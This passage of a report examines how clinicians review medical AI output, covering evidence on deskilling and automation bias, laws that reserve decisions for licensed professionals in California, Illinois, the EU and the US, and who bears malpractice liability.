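The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

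When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Colonoscopies with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI.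 That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a change in the patients would explain it at least as well as deskilling.

Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study also lacked data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

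The change was also oddly fast. The researchers argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to gain or lose much skill over a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, AI probably did not erase their skill that fast. It is more plausible that the doctors paid less attention on the days without AI, and the researchers suggest something similar. Patients would be no better off if this were the cause, but attention should be easier to restore than a lost skill.

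A later study in Norway found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure than counting those in which the doctor found an adenoma.

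| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was gone than before (range: 24% lower to 12% higher). So a small loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish study's 31% drop in odds is unlikely.

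The Norwegian study tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it, so the Norwegian study isn't a true replication. Both results would be right if AI made doctors less attentive only during the period when they were still using it. The inexperienced doctors were also learning during the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years, but it has the same problem.

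### The BMJ criticism

*Clinician in the loop*, a May 2026 article in The BMJ by David Toro-Tobon and colleagues, argues that hospitals can't rely on clinicians as a failsafe for AI. It describes an endocrinologist who reads a thyroid scan as showing a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as probable cancer. Following the AI could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and if the AI is right, treatment is delayed and the doctor may be liable.

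The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. The article argues that this rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can also reliably detect errors in software whose workings they can't see. It also argues that relying on this review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

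In experiments that planted errors in AI advice, doctors let many of them through, even with no patients waiting. But the size of the problem varies. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin diagnosis by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which primary care physicians were about as accurate when the AI was wrong as otherwise. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, and laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when the AI gave a fluent explanation of a wrong answer.

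*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in a real clinic, where some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of specialists who had no chatbot, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is somewhat reassuring, because the specialists apparently did not copy the AI's assessment wholesale. However, nobody had planted errors in the assessments, so the trial can't show how specialists would have responded to bad advice.

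### Measures that researchers have tested

In Xu's study, physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, which favours having the doctor decide first. In the earlier trial by Everett and colleagues, however, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. That AI was usually right, and no one had made its advice wrong on purpose, so deferring to it helped. Even so, 8% of cases scored worse on those decisions after the clinician had consulted the AI, while 36% scored better. Deciding first is therefore a safeguard, but it reduces accuracy somewhat when the AI is good. It added only about a minute per case (11.5 minutes compared with 10.5).

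**A warning about doubtful advice.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up their first trial with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

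This trial is the most direct evidence that a hospital can help doctors resist wrong advice. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light may also have led them to trust three other AIs instead of the first. If all four models made the same mistake, a green light would make doctors even less likely to question it.

The evidence that training helps doctors catch wrong AI advice is weaker. Neither of Qazi's trials had an untrained group for comparison. At Penda Health in Kenya, coaching changed how clinicians responded to the AI's warnings, but it taught them to act on warnings that were mostly sound, not to reject bad ones.

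By one estimate, adding a second reader to the British skin cancer system would catch more than half of the cancers that the software misses, but it would also lead to many more unnecessary assessments. The traffic light uses software to do some of this checking and takes less staff time.

### Measures that still need a test

None of these trials gave some doctors more time than others, so they can't show how much a longer review would help. The Pakistani physicians had far more time than anyone is likely to spend on a routine renewal and still accepted errors. Extra time probably helps only if doctors use it to check the advice against another source, such as the patient's record.

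Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying cognitive forcing, techniques that make doctors stop and think before they accept an answer. For example, a hospital might ask a doctor to name one finding that doesn't fit the AI's diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training could teach clinicians that a withheld prediction carries no information about the patient. Both ideas are still proposals, though inexpensive enough to try.

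Hospitals could also audit their reviewers by planting known errors, as the researchers did. A pharmacist might add a draft renewal of lisinopril for an invented patient whose record mentions a new pregnancy, and see whether the reviewing doctor stops it. The system would have to block such drafts from reaching a pharmacy. In Qazi's first trial, half of the recommendations shown to one group contained errors, and in the second, half of those shown to both groups did. Errors this frequent may have made the physicians more alert, so an audit should plant them rarely enough that the work feels normal.

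### What a hospital should record

To learn whether its reviewers help, a hospital needs to know the share of AI errors they catch, the share of correct proposals they override, and the time they spend on each case. Most systems can log the AI's proposal, the clinician's final decision and the time between them. Determining who was right is harder, because independent clinicians would have to judge a random sample of cases without knowing whether each decision came from the AI or the reviewer. The sample must include proposals the reviewer accepted, since these contain all the errors the reviewer missed.

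Wrongful overrides are fairly easy to measure, but the rate at which reviewers catch the AI's errors is harder to measure because errors are rare. If the AI is 95% accurate, 1,000 cases contain about 950 correct proposals and 50 errors. A reviewer who overrides 48 of the correct proposals has a wrongful override rate of 5%, give or take about 1.5 points. A reviewer who catches 25 of the errors has a catch rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. With a sample of 200 cases and ten errors, the hospital would learn almost nothing about the catch rate. Fifty planted errors provide as much information about it as 1,000 ordinary cases, provided they resemble the AI's real mistakes.

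The hospital should also record how serious each error was, because catching one dangerous prescription can justify many needless changes. It can then weigh the benefit of review against the time spent. At two minutes per case, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours, or 80 minutes for each of the 25 errors caught. If the log shows instead that a doctor approved most drafts within five seconds, the doctor signed them with very little review.

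## Laws that reserve decisions for licensed clinicians, and who is liable

Several recent laws require a person to make or approve certain decisions that involve AI. They differ in which decisions they cover, who may make them and what that person has to do. A hospital may be obeying these laws even if its log shows five-second approvals. Malpractice law, which is much older, determines who pays when a decision injures a patient.

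### California: refusing to pay for care

US health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. California's SB 1120 limits the use of AI in these decisions. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) states that AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions.

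The ban does not mention approvals, so software can probably still approve a request by itself, although another sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional. Treating refusals more strictly makes sense for safety, because a wrong refusal can harm patients' health, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

The first version of the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* required only that a licensed physician "supervises" the AI tools, so one physician could have supervised software that refused thousands of requests. The final version is stricter and requires a licensed professional to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* barred insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" of a refusal. An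 insurer could satisfy that rule by adding one more consideration, but the bill also reserved the decision on medical necessity for a physician or other licensed provider.

The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024) reports that the association sponsored the bill behind the California law, known as the "Physicians Make Decisions Act". Doctors had an interest in the law because they benefit when insurers refuse less of the care they recommend, though many patients benefit too. The law protects physicians less than its nickname suggests, because other competent professionals may also make the decisions.

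### How a signature can satisfy the rule

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to pay for 20 more days of hospital rehabilitation for a patient who has had a stroke. The insurer's AI drafts a refusal on the grounds that physiotherapy at home would be enough. The draft goes to one of the insurer's physicians, who must finish 400 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The physician reads the AI's summary and clicks "deny" without opening the letter in which the doctor explains that the patient lives alone and can't climb the stairs to her flat.

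California requires the insurer to explain the refusal and the criteria it used, and to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Software can fill in all of this, so the letter would look the same whether or not anyone had reviewed the case carefully.

The physician in this example probably broke the law, since reading a summary is not the same as considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to record what the reviewer read. The state can inspect the AI tool and fine an insurer for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. Those penalties will deter few violations if regulators can't tell which refusals had a real review.

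Better records would help, so the state could require insurers to log the AI's proposal, the documents the reviewer opened, the time spent and the final decision. Time alone would be easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave a page open. A stricter rule could make a refusal invalid unless the reviewer had opened the treating clinician's request and written a reason specific to the patient before seeing the AI's draft. The insurer would then have to prove that a review took place.

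Regulators could also compare how often each reviewer changes the AI's drafts with how often that reviewer's refusals are overturned on appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so appealed refusals are not a random sample. Still, a reviewer who changed 1% of the drafts and had 40% of appealed refusals overturned would be worth investigating.

### Illinois: therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, goes further. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but even if they approve its output, they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only with the therapist's "review and approval". The Act does not define that phrase, so therapists signing off with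 little review could be a problem here too.

The Act bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to provide therapy. A company might try to avoid the law by calling its chatbot a wellness guide, though it is unclear whether a conversation counts as "materials".

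The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. But its ban on using AI to detect emotions applies regardless of how accurate the software is or how closely a therapist supervises it. Even if trials showed good results, legislators would have to change the law to relax the ban. The Act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, which makes its effect on psychiatrists unclear.

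### Europe: the power to overrule

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 does not reserve these powers for licensed clinicians or require anyone to approve each output. A veto could therefore satisfy it. Reviewing the system's actions afterwards might too, if someone could stop the system in time. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, interpret the Act more strictly and conclude that clinical decision support software can't function fully autonomously under it.

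According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), human oversight is meant to deal with risks that persist after the AI Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, have been met. The remaining errors are likely to be hard to spot. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act's focus on AI providers, because the design of a system and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias. A provider's on-screen warning about over-reliance will do little good if the hospital gives the doctor 30 seconds per case.

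Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start date to 2 August 2028. The previous date was 2 August 2027, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will cover most systems on the market by the new date only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission has also proposed regulating medical AI mainly through medical device rules, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

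### The United States: an exemption and a bill

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, covers which software the agency regulates as a medical device, not who makes the final decision. Software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines. It must also support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

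Software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review its output independently. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from standard measurements, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

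The FDA is right that a check needs time, but its test depends on the software's intended use rather than on how much time a hospital allows. A doctor with 200 routine prescription renewals to sign may have no more time for each than an emergency doctor would, even though the renewals aren't urgent. The guidance is also non-binding, and it does not require a doctor to read the software's explanation.

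By contrast, a bill in Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill was still with a House committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *The Clinician's Veto* reported in June that the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service, so the bill might have no immediate effect even if it passed.

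| Rule | What it reserves | For whom | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | A physician or another competent licensed professional | Review and consider the request, the history and the circumstances |
| Illinois's therapy law | Therapeutic decisions and conversations | A licensed therapist | Conduct the therapy; review and approve any plan the AI drafts |
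| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The power to overrule or stop high-risk AI | Whoever oversees the system | Understand the output and be able to reject it |
| FDA guidance | Nothing; it exempts some software from device rules | – | Nothing; the software must make independent review possible |
| H.R. 238 (not law) | Nothing; it would open prescribing to AI | – | – |

### Blame for following advice and for rejecting it

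A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent clinician would have done in the same situation, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it. Giorgetti and colleagues note that doctors already follow clinical guidelines partly to reduce their legal risk, and they expect doctors to rely increasingly on AI.

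If a doctor follows a wrong AI recommendation, the patient's lawyer can argue that a competent doctor would have noticed the error. If the doctor rejects a correct one, the lawyer can cite the record to argue that the doctor ignored a warning. Neither choice is automatically negligent, because a competent doctor can follow bad advice that looked sound or reject good advice for a sensible reason. But the court will judge the doctor's decision after the outcome is known.

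### What mock jurors thought

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how ordinary people judge these cases. More than 1,300 participants read about two radiologists who were being sued. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

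Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality when the AI had detected it than when the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. When the AI had detected it, 72.9% found against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells such software. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, said that missing what AI correctly finds "could be worse" for radiologists than missing it without AI.

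Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This is reasonable, because a warning from software that often raises false alarms is weak evidence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 brain scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those plus 72 healthy scans. Four out of five flags would be false, and a radiologist who dismissed one would usually be right. A juror who hears only about the flag that turned out to be correct will greatly overestimate how reliable it was.

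The same team then tested whether it mattered how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed. The AI had flagged it, but the radiologist judged the scan normal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice.

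The second reading made the radiologist look more careful, although the patient's injury was the same. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading to reduce its legal risk without knowing whether the second reading catches more bleeds.

Both experiments used short written cases. A real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides and decides as a group, which might weaken or strengthen these effects. The results still suggest that doctors are legally safer when they agree with the AI. A radiologist worried about liability might order more tests after every flag, including the 72 false ones in the example above.

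### Absorbing blame for the machine

Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys software more accurate than its doctors and makes the doctors "controllers" who only check its output. Because checking is quick, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. The doctors soon have too little time to do anything but accept the software's suggestions. If a suggestion injures a patient, the doctor who accepted it may get most of the blame, although the vendor designed the software and the clinic designed the job. Giorgetti and colleagues call such a doctor a "liability sponge", a phrase they take from Elish and Hwang.

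Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who draws liability away from others, as a heat sink draws heat away from other parts of a machine. Their team ran simulated consultations in which NHS hospital doctors used six kinds of AI support to decide whether to start a patient on insulin or advise a caesarean section. The doctors and the actors who played the patients all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. A court might decide differently, but doctors who believe they will be liable may refuse to use even good software, which is the "off-switch" of the title.

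Illinois's therapy law comes close to making the therapist a liability sink, because a therapist who uses AI must keep "full responsibility" for all its outputs. In the law's defence, the therapist can choose not to use the software, a choice hospital doctors often don't have.

Removing the clinician may also leave patients worse off. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that the person who makes a decision is usually accountable for it, so it becomes unclear who is accountable when nobody reviews the AI's output. They describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify chest X-rays without a trained reader. Patients have no formal way to request that a clinician check the result, and someone whose infection the software misses may go home untreated.

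### Other ways to assign liability

One option is to hold the developer liable, because the company that builds the software knows most about its faults and can correct them for every patient at once. The manufacturer of LumineticsCore, a diabetic eye test, already accepts liability for it. *The Clinician's Veto* suggests dividing responsibility, so that the developer is responsible when the AI acts confidently on a kind of patient it has too little information about, and the clinician is responsible for choosing among several defensible treatments.

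However, developers don't control how hospitals use their products. A hospital that sets the alert threshold of a sepsis model too high will miss cases that the same model would catch elsewhere. Patients may also struggle to prove that a model was defective when even experts can't explain its output. Small companies might not be able to pay damages, and larger ones might stop offering their software for the patients most likely to sue.

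**Several parties share liability.** Giorgetti and colleagues want the doctor's share to reflect how much control the doctor actually had. Under this approach, a hospital that allowed 30 seconds for each review would be liable for that decision. This is probably the fairest arrangement in principle, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure each party's contribution. The patient could wait years while the doctor, hospital and developer blamed one another. Some legal systems let the patient collect the full amount from any liable party, who must then recover the others' shares from them. This speeds up compensation, but the doctor could still have to pay first.

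**The AI has its own licence and insurance.** A state could license an AI to do specific tasks and require an insurance policy that pays injured patients. Insurers would then have a reason to audit the software, and hospitals could see from a high premium that the software was risky. H.R. 238 would create something like the licence, but its two conditions don't include insurance.

Insurers would find such a policy hard to price, because they have few past claims to base premiums on and the same fault can injure many people at once. If one fault led to 100 claims of $300,000 each, the insurer would owe $30 million. Suspending the licence would protect future patients but could leave everyone who depended on the service without their drugs. The AMA also opposes licensing AI as a physician, though a licence limited to renewals would be much narrower than a physician's.

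### Fear of lawsuits as a motive

Doctors who expect to be sued have a reason to want control, because they don't want to be liable for decisions they didn't make. This reason is separate from protecting patients or the profession's status, and it could explain some of the opposition to autonomous AI in surveys.

Fear of liability doesn't always make doctors more careful. If juries punish doctors for disagreeing with an AI that was correct, a worried doctor may insist on making the final decision but then approve whatever the AI recommends, leaving the patient with little independent judgement.

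Changing who pays could help to separate these motives. If a hospital and developer took on all the liability and doctors then stopped asking to approve every decision, fear of lawsuits would have been an important reason for asking. The NHS offers a partial test, since it normally pays compensation when its hospital doctors are negligent, yet the doctors in Lawton's study still expected to be held liable. They may not have been thinking only about money, because a doctor can also lose a licence or a reputation, which insurance can't replace.
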